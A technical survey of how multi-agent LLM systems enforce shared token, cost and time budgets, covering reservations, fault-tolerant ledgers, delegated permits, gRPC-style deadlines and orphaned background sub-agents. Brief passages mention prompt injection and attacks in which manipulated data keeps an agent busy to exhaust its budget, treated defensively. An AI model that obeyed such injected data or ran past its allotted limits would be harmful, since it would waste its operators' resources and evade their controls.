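If every agent stays within its share, valid allocations guarantee that the total stays within the parent's budget. But like the spending cap in Managed Agents, this software checks use only between actions, because a call's token count is known only after it finishes. The sub-agent must therefore have been below 40,000 tokens before its last action, which must have used more than 16,000. Ye and Tan acknowledge the problem and treat their limits as protection against further calls.

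The recommended reserve wouldn't have covered this overrun either. With a total of 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve would fall 6,000 tokens short, and a 15% reserve 1,000 short. A parent that relies on the reserve should base it on the largest call its sub-agents might make, not on a fixed percentage.

Quality scores varied much less with contracts (a standard deviation of 1.75, compared with 9.07 without them). But Ye and Tan note that one failed report in the group without contracts caused much of this difference. Excluding that report, the variance was only 1.4 times as high without contracts as with them, and they put the probability of a real difference at 88.5%. The claim that contracts eliminate catastrophic failures is therefore based largely on one failure in 50 runs without contracts.

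### What valid allocations do not cover

A parent also uses tokens when it plans the work and reads the reports. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires the parent's own use plus the budgets of its sub-agents to stay within the parent's budget at every level of delegation. A program can check the planned budgets in a single pass through the graph of agents, before any model call.

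The paper says that Agent Contracts, by contrast, enforces conservation only after agents have used resources. That is partly unfair, because Agent Contracts does check allocations when a parent delegates. The paper's own advance check can catch an impossible plan sooner, but only if the developer knows the agents and their budgets beforehand. If a parent decides to start more sub-agents during the work, another check is needed at that point. The guarantee also depends on a tracker that keeps each agent within its own budget, so a large last call can still push an agent over its limit.

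A different gap arises when a coordinator reclaims budget that a worker has already committed. In an example from Zhu and Wang (2026), *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, a coordinator may authorise two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and returns A's allocation to the pool. B uses it to pay again, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments instead of two, although every allocation looked valid.

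An orphaned sub-agent could do the same with tokens. Suppose the analyst in the earlier example has used 10,000 of its 30,000 tokens when the parent stops waiting and returns the other 20,000 to the pool. The pool then holds 50,000. If the analyst keeps working and the parent hands out the whole pool, the group can use 120,000 tokens.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep an amount charged until there is reliable evidence of what happened. A timeout isn't evidence, because the work may still finish. Their ledger must always satisfy

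available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

The quarantined part covers actions whose outcome is unknown. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the amount is forfeited and no agent may use it again. Some of the budget may therefore be wasted, which is reasonable for payments but may be excessive for a few thousand tokens. Zhu and Wang tested the method with formal model checking and with programs they crashed on purpose, but not with language models. Their proofs assume that every protected action passes through a trusted gateway.

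Another argument for dividing budgets in advance is that sub-agents may lose contact with one another. A sub-agent then cannot tell whether another has already spent a shared amount, so it can safely continue only with budget that belongs to it alone.

Ye's library also lets agents share one budget without dividing it into individual shares. In an example on PyPI, a coordinator, a researcher and a summariser share 50,000 tokens, 25 calls and $2. Agents that work in parallel may then try to use the same remaining tokens at once.

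## Token Budgets and Docker: several sub-agents spending from one budget

Docker, the container software company, also makes a tool for running agents. According to Docker's *Budget*, a developer defines a budget by name, with a maximum cost, number of tokens or working time, and lists that name in the settings of each agent that will share it. In Docker's example, two agents share a budget of $0.03, so they can spend three cents in total rather than three cents each.

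Sub-agents share one budget because separate allowances would let a run spend up to the limit multiplied by the number of sub-agents. Docker also offers a budget for the whole run, which counts every sub-agent's work and applies on top of any named budget. The run stops as soon as any of these budgets runs out.

Some of Docker's choices avoid problems that other products have. A misspelled budget name causes an error at the start, whereas Claude Code ignores a misspelled turn cap. The budget covers the whole session, so a new message doesn't refill it. When a budget stops a run, Docker shows the user which limit it was and how far the run exceeded it, for example "$0.0312 of $0.0300".

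As this example shows, runs can go slightly over budget, because Docker checks the limits only between turns and, like Managed Agents, lets work in progress finish. A larger gap is that models without a known price, such as those on a company's own server, add nothing to the recorded cost, although Docker shows a warning and lets developers enter a price.

Microsoft accidentally multiplied a shared budget while building TokenOps, an open-source system for controlling the cost of agent runs. In its test, a research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs under one budget of $2. Each program kept its own count of spending in memory, starting from zero, so together they could have spent $4 while every check passed. The developers fixed this by moving the count into a ledger that both programs read and update.

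### Two calls of 8 from a budget of 10

One ledger was enough for Microsoft's two agents because the summariser started only after the researcher had finished. Sub-agents that run at the same time can still overspend a shared sum. Suppose that 10 units remain and that sub-agents A and B each want to make a call costing 8:

1. A reads the balance, finds 10 units and approves its call.
2. While A's call is running, B reads the balance. It is still 10, so B approves its call too.
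3. Both calls finish, and the sub-agents have spent 16 units.

Both checks were correct when they ran. The overspending happens because time passes between reading the balance and recording the cost. With language models, that gap can last minutes, since nobody knows the exact cost of a call until the answer is complete. If *n* sub-agents all read the same balance *R*, each can approve a call costing up to *R*, and together they can spend *n* × *R*, just as they could if each had a separate allowance of *R*.

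A lock is the usual remedy. It lets only one agent at a time read and change the balance. But if A held the lock until its call finished, B would have to wait, and the sub-agents would no longer run in parallel. A should therefore hold the lock just long enough to make a reservation, which means subtracting the maximum cost of the call from the balance. After the call, the software records the actual cost and returns the rest. It allows a call only if

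spent + reserved + maximum cost of the call ≤ budget.

In the example, A reserves 8 units and leaves 2. B then needs 0 + 8 + 8 = 16 units under this rule, so the software refuses B's call before it uses any of the budget.

Dividing the 10 units beforehand would also prevent the overspending. With 5 units each, however, neither sub-agent could make its call.

### A budget that the program cannot copy

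A lock works only if the developer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan, who compiled the catalogue of budget overruns, also wrote Token Budgets, a library that makes some of these mistakes impossible. It is for Rust, a programming language with unusually strict rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data.

In Khan's library, only one part of the program can hold a budget at a time, and a part that passes its budget on no longer has it. In most languages, by contrast, a budget is a number that any part of the program can copy. Splitting a budget of 100 units into 60 and 40 uses up the original, so a parent can keep the 60 and give a sub-agent the 40, but it can't go on spending from the 100. Spending also uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one. When the sub-agent finishes, the parent can merge what is left with its own share.

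The compiler enforces these rules, so a developer who breaks one finds out before the agents run and spend any of the budget. Khan wrote three faulty programs: one gave the same budget to two sub-agents, another copied it, and the third used the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three.

The compiler can't determine how much of its budget a model call will use, so the program still has to enforce the limit by ordinary subtraction as it runs. The compiler also can't stop code that has permission to create budgets from creating too many. Khan restricts that permission to files on a short list, which at least makes them easy to review. A program may also discard a budget, for instance when a sub-agent fails with 30 units left. Those units are lost, but this can only lead to underspending.

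Khan tested the approach with three sub-agents that ran at the same time and each tried to make one call. In most versions of the test, a call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), and the software estimated a maximum of 31.

| Version | Budget | Runs over budget | Calls allowed per run | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
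| Rust, budget split in three | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 (shorter prompt) |

The unsafe version checked the balance before each call and recorded the usage afterwards, so all three sub-agents saw 60 units available and together spent 69. None of the four careful versions overspent (Khan's abstract counts only three). One of the four was an ordinary Python counter with a lock, so avoiding the error doesn't require Rust, but in Rust the developer can't forget the precaution.

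The zeros have a different explanation at each budget. With a budget of 60, splitting gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the estimated 31, so the software refused every call and stayed within budget only because no work was done. With a budget of 100, all three calls went through, but the unsafe version would also have stayed within budget, because 69 is less than 100.

The locked counter was also stricter than necessary. After the first call returned 8 unused units, the counter had 37 left, enough to reserve 31 for another call. If the refused sub-agents had waited and asked again, two of the three sub-agents could have finished, using 46 units in total.

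The 30 runs provide less evidence than 30 varied runs would, because Khan set the model to give almost the same answer every time. Khan describes the result as a demonstration of the mechanism, not a statistical effect. A demonstration is enough here, because the question is whether the error can happen and whether a lock prevents it.

Few developers can currently use the library. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, and his Python version can check for misuse mainly at runtime. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates did just as well. Most developers would get the same protection from a lock and a reservation, as long as every call goes through them.

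### Before or after the call

Khan also compared limits that take effect at different moments. The agent in this test kept retrying a failing step, and the cap was $0.0054, or 540 units. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap, usually over ten runs. Like LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are kits for building agents. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests to model providers.

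| Limit | When it acts | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | After a set number of steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | After a set number of iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | After a set number of turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check in the agent program | After each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
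| LiteLLM budget | After each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Token Budgets in Rust | Before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The 1,395% figure is total spending as a share of the cap. The agent spent 7,532 units, so it exceeded the cap by 1,295%. Khan doesn't criticise the counters for this, since they were never meant to limit costs, but he includes them because developers use them that way. The same four turns in AutoGen cost from a third of the cap to nine times as much, depending on the model.

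A run may also fail before its counter takes effect. CrewAI's runs with Llama failed because the model wrote tool calls in an invalid format, and the software ran out of internal retries before the agent reached its fifth iteration.

The checks after each call let one excess call through and refused the next. With Claude, that call took spending to 168% of the cap, but only because the cap was about half a cent. The excess of 366 units, or $0.0037, would be negligible with a cap of $5. Checking after each call is therefore good enough when calls are cheap compared with the budget, but much riskier for large or simultaneous requests, as with the cap in Managed Agents.

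Token Budgets never exceeded the cap, but with Claude it never made a call, because the estimated maximum cost of the first request was already too high. In separate runs, an agent without protection stopped on its own after spending 66% of the same cap. The runs aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that reservation can block a job that would have stayed within the cap.

With a larger cap of $0.02, the library could allow some calls. On Claude Sonnet 4 it stayed within this cap in all 30 runs, while the other five limits failed every time. In a similar comparison on Claude Haiku 4.5, the library, a locked Python counter and Agent Contracts each allowed one call and refused the next. Khan notes that Agent Contracts can do this only if the developer uses its advance check before every call. His best evidence comes from 160 runs with more varied model output, in which the library never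 overspent or wrongly refused a call.

### What reservation costs

A reservation protects the budget only if it covers the most a call can use. Khan's Rust library counts the bytes in the whole request, adds the longest permitted answer and applies a safety margin. A Python imitation also checked before each call, but its cruder estimate reserved too little, and it spent 168% of the cap on Claude and 153% on Llama.

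By default the library reserves four to six times what a call actually uses. Across 5,190 calls the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls with very high reservations raise the mean. An estimator that adjusts to earlier calls lowers the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens in advance gives a nearly exact figure but adds about one to two seconds to every call.

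A high reservation mainly makes the last part of the budget hard to use. It doesn't make the work more expensive, because the software returns the unused part after each call. Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust kit for building agents, and ran 40 tasks with a cap of five cents. The software completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. An average call cost about 0.18 cents, but the software reserved 5.64 times as much, or about 1.04 cents. Only 0.96 cents remained, so almost a fifth of the cap went unused.

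Four sub-agents then shared a budget of five cents and spent 4.00 cents in total. They made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, because the software served requests in the order they arrived. A shared budget limits total spending but doesn't guarantee each sub-agent a share. A developer who needs results from all four would have to set aside a minimum for each.

Reasoning models are harder to budget for because they produce hidden text before they answer, and providers charge for it. According to Khan, this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the limit on output tokens may not cover it. When it doesn't, the library can't calculate a true maximum. Khan recommends limiting reasoning with the provider's settings first and treating the budget as a second safeguard. For these models, the reserved amount was 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

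The software also depends on the provider to report each call's usage accurately. In a simulation with a cap of $0.02, Khan found no overspending when the reports were accurate. When the provider reported only half of the real usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, and when it reported a fifth, all of them did. The counter can't detect underreporting by itself. In the one-fifth case, comparing the counter with the provider's bill after every three calls reduced the average excess from 138% of the cap to 23%.

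### Why a monthly cap comes too late for a single run

A monthly cap on an account acts later than any of the limits in Khan's comparison. Microsoft objects to relying on such caps partly because of this delay and partly because they usually apply to an access key or a team rather than a single run. Hundreds of runs may share one key, and a run may use several keys, providers and programs. When spending suddenly rises, the total for a key doesn't show which run is responsible, and disabling the key would stop the healthy runs too.

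TokenOps attaches each run's identifier to every call, including calls by sub-agents, and counts them all towards one budget. It enforces the budget without using a model to make decisions. At about 80% of the budget, it tries to keep the run going at a lower cost by switching to a cheaper model and telling the agent to answer from what it has. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, it limits the length of the answer or stops the run. At the cap, it stops the run and refuses further calls until a person allows them.

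To test this, the developers gave the research agent search results with sentences cut off and prices hidden. The agent could not finish its task and kept searching. TokenOps issued its warning, shortened the next answer, and then ended the run.

Microsoft also reports results from 27 trials with two other agent systems, browser-use and MetaGPT. Average spending per run fell from $0.068 without limits to $0.014 with TokenOps, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they compare TokenOps with having no limits, so a plain spending cap might have achieved much of the saving. Microsoft concedes that TokenOps can't determine whether an answer is correct, so a run that ends early with a poor answer may count as a success.

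Simultaneous calls can still exceed a TokenOps budget. By default, each program reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger just after a call, so two programs could each approve a call before either update arrives. Microsoft offers a stricter check that reads the shared ledger every time, which adds a network request to each call. Developers who run sub-agents in parallel should probably accept that delay and make sure the software also reserves the money.

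### When an agent or coordinator fails

Reservation works as long as the program that keeps the balance stays up and receives the outcome of each call. After a crash, it may have lost both the balance and the outcome of a call. If it returns the reserved amount but the call had succeeded, the agents can spend the same money twice, as with the three payments. If it never returns the amount, part of the budget is lost.

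To keep its ledger correct after a crash, the protocol by Zhu and Wang saves every change before acting on it:

1. When a parent gives budget to a sub-agent, the software removes it from the parent's balance in the same step.
2. Before the sub-agent acts, the software saves a reservation with the exact action, its maximum cost, the recipient and an identifier that stays the same if the sub-agent tries again.
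3. The software puts the reservation in quarantine and saves a signed permit. A gateway checks this permit before it accepts the action.
4. If the gateway confirms the action, the software charges the actual cost. It does so only once, even if the confirmation arrives several times.
5. If there is proof that the action did not happen, the reserved amount becomes available again.
6. If nobody can find out, the amount stays in quarantine, or the software writes it off permanently.

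If a sub-agent crashes between the third and fourth steps, its replacement finds the saved reservation and can query the gateway using its identifier. Without that reservation, the replacement would see an untouched balance and might repeat a payment that had already gone through.

The replacement also receives a higher generation number, which lets the gateway refuse new requests from the old sub-agent if it is still running. But Zhu and Wang never treat the new number as evidence that an earlier request failed, since the gateway may have accepted that request before the number changed.

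Another error can occur when two agents pass work to the same specialist. If both refer to the same 10 units, a program that adds up what the specialist received will count 20. The protocol therefore records where each unit came from and counts it only once.

The model checking covered every possible sequence of events in a small model of the system, and spending stayed within the budget there and in the crash tests. Zhu and Wang also deliberately added two errors, one of which returned money after a timeout. The tests detected both, which makes the positive results more credible, but a small model can't cover every situation in a large system.

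For model calls, developers can simply charge the full reservation whenever the outcome is unknown, as Khan's library does for failed calls. At worst, this wastes the difference between the maximum and the actual cost, usually a few cents. The full protocol also works between separate programs, whereas Khan's library protects budgets only within one.

### Limits that shrink at every level

A sub-agent that starts its own sub-agents also has to pass on limits, and it should not be able to pass on more than it has. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, enforce this with signed digital permits. Each permit names an agent, an action and a resource, and sets a number of calls, an expiry time and how many further levels of delegation it allows. A parent can derive a permit for a sub-agent only if

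*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*,

where *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the remaining depth. The marked letters belong to the sub-agent.

Suppose a parent agent may search a database up to ten times until 14:10 and delegate through two more levels. It could let a sub-agent make four searches until 14:05 and delegate through one more level, but it couldn't grant 12 searches or a permit that lasts until 14:15. Each delegation must reduce the number of levels left, so the chain must end.

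A gateway verifies each call by tracing the sub-agent's permit back to the original. At every level, it checks the permit's signature and limits, and whether anyone has revoked it. Revoking a parent's permit therefore also stops its sub-agents from making more calls, including orphans that the parent has lost track of.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, applies a similar rule to six ceilings, among them computing cost, delegation depth and the number of irreversible actions. None of them can rise from parent to sub-agent. Muruaga also requires a sub-agent to inherit what the chain has already used. If a parent has spent $6 of a $10 ceiling, a sub-agent that started from zero could spend another $10 without exceeding its own ceiling. If it inherits the $6, it can spend only $4:

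ceiling′ − used′ ≤ ceiling − used.

Muruaga proves this property for a score of how much damage an agent could do, but the arithmetic is the same for money. He also tested the software in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight levels.

These rules compare each sub-agent with its parent but not with its siblings. A parent with ten calls could give each of five sub-agents a permit for ten. Every permit would satisfy *b*′ ≤ *b*, but the group could make 50 calls. Two siblings that both inherit the $6 could spend $4 each, bringing the total to $14. Narrower limits therefore need a shared counter or Ye and Tan's conservation rule, which caps the sum of the shares at the parent's budget.

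The main experiments in both papers are about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. They give good reasons to check permissions outside the model, but little evidence about how well the rules control spending.

### Bounded Autonomy: one budget per subtask

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines reservation with strict handling of failures. Before work starts, trusted software called the host loads a fixed plan of subtasks. Every model and tool call then goes through the host's gateway. The gateway defends against attacks like Forcepoint's, in which manipulated data keeps an agent busy.

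Each subtask receives a token budget once. The agent can't get another by trying again, restarting or changing its name. It can move on only after the host has independently checked its claim to have finished, for example by looking up an order in the shop's records.

To set the budgets, Chen and colleagues study complete runs without an attack and calculate how many tokens each subtask needed at the start. For calls with actual use *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and reserved maximums *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the necessary budget comes down to

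*Y* = maxⱼ (*c*₁ + … + *c*ⱼ₋₁ + *q*ⱼ).

Before each call, the budget has to cover the tokens already used plus the maximum the next call could use. Take three calls with inputs of 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each may produce up to 4,000 tokens of output but produces only 500. The subtask uses 2,500 + 5,500 + 8,500 = 16,500 tokens. But before the last call it has used 8,000 and must reserve another 12,000 (8,000 for input and 4,000 for output), so it needs a budget of 20,000. With a budget of 16,500, the gateway would refuse the last call even though the subtask would have stayed within the budget.

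The host takes a cautious estimate based on these runs or the maximum for the subtask's first call, whichever is higher, and adds a margin. If the total exceeds the available budget, the host stops the ordinary work instead of quietly granting less.

For each call, the gateway reserves the call's maximum number of tokens, sends the request, records the actual use and then decides whether the agent may see the result. If a request's outcome is unknown, the gateway keeps the tokens reserved, as Zhu and Wang's protocol does. If a call uses more than its maximum, the gateway ends the run.

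The most distinctive part is the recovery pool, a fixed share of the total that the host sets aside at the start for subtasks that fail or run out of tokens. With a total of 100,000 tokens and a share of 10%, ordinary work gets 90,000 and all recovery attempts together get 10,000. The whole run also has a limit on recovery attempts, and nothing refills the pool. If each failure brought a fresh budget, an attacker could obtain more tokens by causing failures. With a fixed pool, however, one difficult recovery may leave nothing for a later subtask that did not cause its own failure.

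Chen and colleagues report that in their experiments the system limited total token use, weakened the attacks and still let ordinary tasks succeed. The limit on tokens follows from the design as long as the gateway and the provider's token counts are reliable. The success of ordinary tasks is more informative, because a gateway can always save tokens by refusing work.

Because the plan is fixed, an agent can change how it works within a subtask but can't create new subtasks with their own budgets. This prevents fan-out. The system therefore suits jobs with known steps, such as processing a refund, but not a research agent that learns how many sub-agents it needs only as it works.

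## Deadlines: gRPC, AWS guidance and Docker's background agents

Budgets can't stop a sub-agent stuck waiting for a reply that never comes. Developers of distributed systems, in which programs on different computers call one another, had this problem long before AI agents and solved it with deadlines.

### How gRPC passes on the remaining time

gRPC is an open-source system that lets a program call a function on another computer. It sets no deadline by default, so according to gRPC's *Deadlines*, a program can wait for a response "effectively forever". Each waiting request also holds resources such as memory, and gRPC's developers warn that enough of them can slow a service down or crash it.

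In gRPC, a timeout is a length of time, such as two seconds, and a deadline is a point in time, such as 13:00:02. The difference matters when one call leads to another. In gRPC's example, a client requests a user's profile at 13:00:00 and allows two seconds. The server works for half a second and then needs the user's transactions from a billing server. gRPC gives the billing server the remaining 1.5 seconds, because with a new two-second timeout it could keep working for half a second after the client had given up.

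gRPC sends the remaining time rather than the deadline because the clocks on two computers may differ. Java and Go programs pass the time on by default, but C++ programs do so only if the developer turns this on. Newton-King, in *Reliable gRPC services with deadlines and cancellation*, notes that developers who pass it on by hand can easily forget a call. When Microsoft's .NET passes deadlines on automatically, the earliest one applies. A server with ten seconds left can give the next call five seconds, but setting fifteen would still leave that call only ten.

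### Why a timeout on every call is not enough

Suppose that a sub-agent makes ten tool calls one after another. Each attempt has a timeout of 60 seconds, and the software tries each call up to three times. The calls can then take

10 × 3 × 60 = 1,800 seconds,

or 30 minutes, without any attempt exceeding its timeout. The model's own working time comes on top.

The tianpan.co blog post *Agent Latency Budgets Are Trees, Not Lines* (2026) gives a smaller example. An agent that should answer within six seconds plans for four seconds and then makes three tool calls, each with a ten-second timeout, so it may take 34 seconds. This assumes that the calls run one after another. If they ran in parallel, the total could still reach 14 seconds, more than twice the target.

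With a deadline for the whole task, the software can limit each attempt to

min(60, deadline − current time).

If the sub-agent with ten slow calls has 600 seconds, the first three calls use 540 seconds and the fourth gets a single attempt. Similarly, gRPC in .NET applies one deadline to a call and all its retries, and skips any retries left when the deadline passes.

Retries can also outdate the remaining time shown to a model. *Wall-Clock Deadline Drift* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a request that kept a user waiting for 46 seconds. The software had retried a call in the background, and the model kept planning as if it still had the time already spent. Since models track elapsed time poorly, the software should recalculate the remaining time just before every model call.

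### AWS: pass the remaining time to every sub-agent

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, applies the same principle to agents. In *AGENTSUS01-BP01 Design specialized agents with explicit resource boundaries*, it tells developers to pass the remaining time, tokens and retries to every sub-agent. Otherwise, AWS says, the total cost is unbounded, whatever limits the first agent has. That is a little too strong, because a shared budget like Docker's can also limit the total. But a sub-agent that receives the remaining time can plan its work around it.

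Whether the limit is enforced depends on the software. Step Functions, an AWS service that runs workflows, enforces any timeout that developers set on a nested workflow. For Strands, a kit for building agents, AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* suggests putting the remaining budget in the sub-agent's system prompt or in the data supplied when it starts. A limit in the system prompt is only advisory, and one in the startup data is enforced only if the developer's program reads it and stops the sub-agent in time.

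AWS treats time and tokens alike, but a parent agent can't pass them on to its sub-agents in the same way. Sub-agents that run in parallel use time simultaneously, so a parent with 420 seconds left can give all 420 to each of five sub-agents. Their token use adds up, so the parent has to divide its remaining tokens among them or have them draw on a shared limit.

### A parent with 600 seconds

Suppose that a parent has 600 seconds and keeps the last 60 for combining results. Its sub-agents must therefore report by second 540. A sub-agent that starts at second 120 can run for

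600 − 60 − 120 = 420 seconds.

If the sub-agent needs 30 seconds to write its report, it must stop new work after 390 seconds, at second 510. The table adds a nested sub-agent, which the first sub-agent starts at second 300.

| Agent | Starts at second | Stops new work at | Must finish by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 540 | 600 |
| Sub-agent | 120 | 510 | 540 |
| Nested sub-agent | 300 | 480 | 510 |

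The nested sub-agent has 210 seconds, including 30 for its own report. Each further level of delegation takes another reserve out of the remaining time, so deep delegation makes little sense when time is short.

Work started before the cutoff for new work at second 510 must also finish by then. A tool call that starts at second 505 with the usual 60-second timeout could run until second 565, past the sub-agent's deadline and well into the parent's reserve. The software should limit this call to five seconds or refuse it.

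Delays before the start cause a similar problem. If the parent passes on "420 seconds" but the sub-agent waits 40 seconds for a free slot, the sub-agent may run until second 580 and leave the parent only 20 seconds. When both agents run on the same computer, the parent can avoid this by passing on the deadline as a clock time.

The software can send the sub-agent a message at second 510 telling it to report now. tianpan.co's *Timeout-Aware Agent Design* (2026) recommends such a message shortly before the timeout and says models are reasonably good at shortening their work when told to. But like Hermes's warning, the message may arrive too late, so the software still needs to end the run at second 540.

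### Docker: the wait ends, but the sub-agent continues

Docker's tool for running agents treats the end of a parent's wait as separate from the end of a sub-agent's work. A parent can start a sub-agent in the background, do other work and later call a wait tool to collect the result. According to Docker's *Background Agents Tool*, one call can cover up to 100 sub-agents. The call waits up to 300 seconds by default for the whole group, and the parent can extend this limit to 3,600 seconds.

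When the 300 seconds are up, the parent receives the results that are ready and the current output of the unfinished sub-agents, which keep running. The limit applies only to the parent's wait, and cancelling that wait doesn't stop the sub-agents either.

In the 600-second example, a wait that begins at second 120 with Docker's default of 300 seconds ends at second 420. The sub-agents still have 120 seconds left, and the parent can call the wait tool again. If the parent writes its final answer instead, the sub-agents become orphans. They can keep calling models and tools, and Docker adds their cost to the session's total, although no agent is waiting for the results. An orphan runs until it finishes, reaches a budget limit, or is stopped, for example by shutting down the whole program.

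Docker shows the number of background sub-agents on screen even after the parent agent has finished, so a person watching may notice them, but an unattended job needs a more reliable solution. Docker also has a tool for stopping sub-agents, but if the parent is responsible for using it, cleanup depends on the model calling it. It would be safer for the developer's program to stop all remaining sub-agents when the parent ends, except any the program has deliberately allowed to continue.

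Some of what the wait tool returns is also easy to misread. `all_done` means that every sub-agent has exited, including those that failed. The tool cuts each sub-agent's output off at 4 KiB, about 4,000 characters of English text, and marks it as truncated. A parent that overlooks the mark could mistake the first few paragraphs of a long report for all of it.

Sometimes it is better to let a sub-agent continue. gRPC's developers say that whether a server should finish a request after the client has given up depends on the situation. Finishing can be worthwhile if the result takes a lot of work to produce and the server can store it for later requests. If a sub-agent is 50 minutes into a one-hour test run that somebody will need tomorrow, stopping it to save the last ten minutes might waste the work already done.

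But a sub-agent that continues needs its own deadline, and it has to save its result where someone will find it. Docker may delete finished tasks when its task history is full, so saving the result to a file is safer than leaving it uncollected.

### Background sub-agents in Claude Code and Codex

In Claude Code, the parent receives a background sub-agent's report as a notification, so it doesn't need a wait tool. By default, Claude can't wait for a sub-agent in an interactive session. The user first has to turn off fork mode, which lets Claude start sub-agents with a copy of the whole conversation.

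Sub-agents normally wait for the nested sub-agents they start. In scripts and programs that use the Agent SDK, however, turning fork mode off makes nested sub-agents run in the background, so their parent may finish first. Anthropic says that a nested sub-agent then reports to the main conversation instead.

In Claude Code, Claude can also send a message to resume a sub-agent that it stopped itself. If the user stopped the sub-agent, Claude Code rejects the message and tells Claude that the sub-agent was cancelled, so only the user can restart it.

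By contrast, when many sub-agents are running, Codex waits for all the requested results and then gives one combined answer, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. One stuck sub-agent can therefore delay the results of the others. If five sub-agents each have an independent 95% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 77% (0.95⁵). The user can ask Codex to stop a slow sub-agent.

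Codex, like Docker, treats waiting for a sub-agent and closing it as separate steps. *Codex CLI Subagents* (2026) describes both as tool calls that the parent model makes, which may help explain how the session in Khan's catalogue could start 24 sub-agents and close only 14. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) describes a newer proactive mode in which Codex can start sub-agents without an explicit request, so a user may not know there are any to stop.

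Codex has a time limit for sub-agents in one experimental feature, which reads a table and starts a sub-agent for each row. Each sub-agent times out after 1,800 seconds by default, but this doesn't limit the whole job. If a table has 100 rows and six sub-agents run at a time, Codex needs 17 rounds, which can take up to eight and a half hours. Each sub-agent must report its result with a specific tool call, and Codex marks the row as an error if the sub-agent exits without making that call.

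### What cancellation leaves behind

Ending a sub-agent's loop prevents further model calls, but other work may continue. gRPC's *Cancellation* explains that gRPC generally can't interrupt the code handling a request. It only signals that the client has cancelled, so the code has to check for the signal regularly and stop itself. Newton-King warns that in .NET, the server's code keeps running after the deadline until it completes. To make it stop sooner, the developer has to pass the signal to slow operations such as database queries.

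A tool call in progress may therefore succeed after the software has cancelled it. Suppose a sub-agent asks a shop's payment service for a refund and reaches its deadline a second later. The software records a timeout, but the customer may still get the money. As in Zhu and Wang's protocol, a replacement sub-agent should find out what happened before it tries again.

Cancelling a model request may not avoid its cost either. Bernstein's *Orchestrator hardening primitives*, the documentation of a program that coordinates coding agents, treats the cost as incurred once the request is sent.

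Programs the sub-agent started can also outlast it. In Claude Code, a background sub-agent can finish its turn while a shell command it started is still running. On most operating systems, ending a program doesn't automatically end the programs it launched. A test server could keep occupying a network port, for example, and a rented machine could keep costing money. If the developer runs each sub-agent in its own container, stopping the container ends all the processes inside it but doesn't shut down the rented machine.

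Half-made changes are often the most serious problem. Suppose a sub-agent is renaming a function in 40 files and the software stops it after 25. The other 15 still use the old name, so the code probably doesn't run. Stopping the sub-agent doesn't undo its edits, because they are ordinary changes on the disk.

One solution is for the sub-agent to work on a copy. Claude Code can give a sub-agent its own copy of the code repository, which the parent can discard if the work is incomplete. Docker's wait tool doesn't provide this separation, and Docker advises separate workspaces for coding agents that run at the same time. For a database, the developer can group changes into a transaction, so that either all or none take effect. Neither method can undo an email or payment that has already been sent.

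For changes that can't be undone, tianpan.co suggests using the timeout to prevent a change from starting when too little time is left, not to interrupt it halfway. This is sensible, but the software needs to know roughly how long the change will take. The longest time measured in earlier runs would be a better estimate than the model's own forecast, given how often the models in *BAGEN* underestimated what they still needed.

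In Docker, after a parent stops a sub-agent, the sub-agent can still show `done: false` while it exits, so it may still be changing files. If the parent starts a replacement immediately, two agents could be editing the same code.

### Extending a deadline when there is progress

A fixed deadline will sometimes end slow but useful work, which is why Nous Research removed the fixed time limit from Hermes. The simplest remedy is a longer deadline, and AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* suggests rounding timeouts up to avoid unnecessary terminations. gRPC's developers say there is no single right value. They recommend estimating how long the whole system takes, considering which calls run one after another, and keeping the deadline in a setting that operators can change without releasing new software.

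A longer deadline makes little difference when sub-agents finish early, but it lets stuck ones run for longer. AWS also proposes stopping the agent at planned checkpoints, for example after it has made a plan and again after it has gathered information. A person or program then decides whether the work should continue, change or end. The software saves the agent's state so it can resume where it stopped.

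Extensions tied to progress work in a similar way. Suppose the sub-agent in the 600-second example has to review 40 files and has finished 30 by second 510. It has taken 13 seconds per file, so the remaining ten would take about 130 seconds. It would finish the review at second 640 and its report at second 670, and the parent would finish at second 730.

The parent has to finish by second 600, so only whoever set that deadline can grant this extension. If they agree to 730 seconds, the parent can pass the extra time to the sub-agent. If they refuse, the sub-agent should report on the 30 files.

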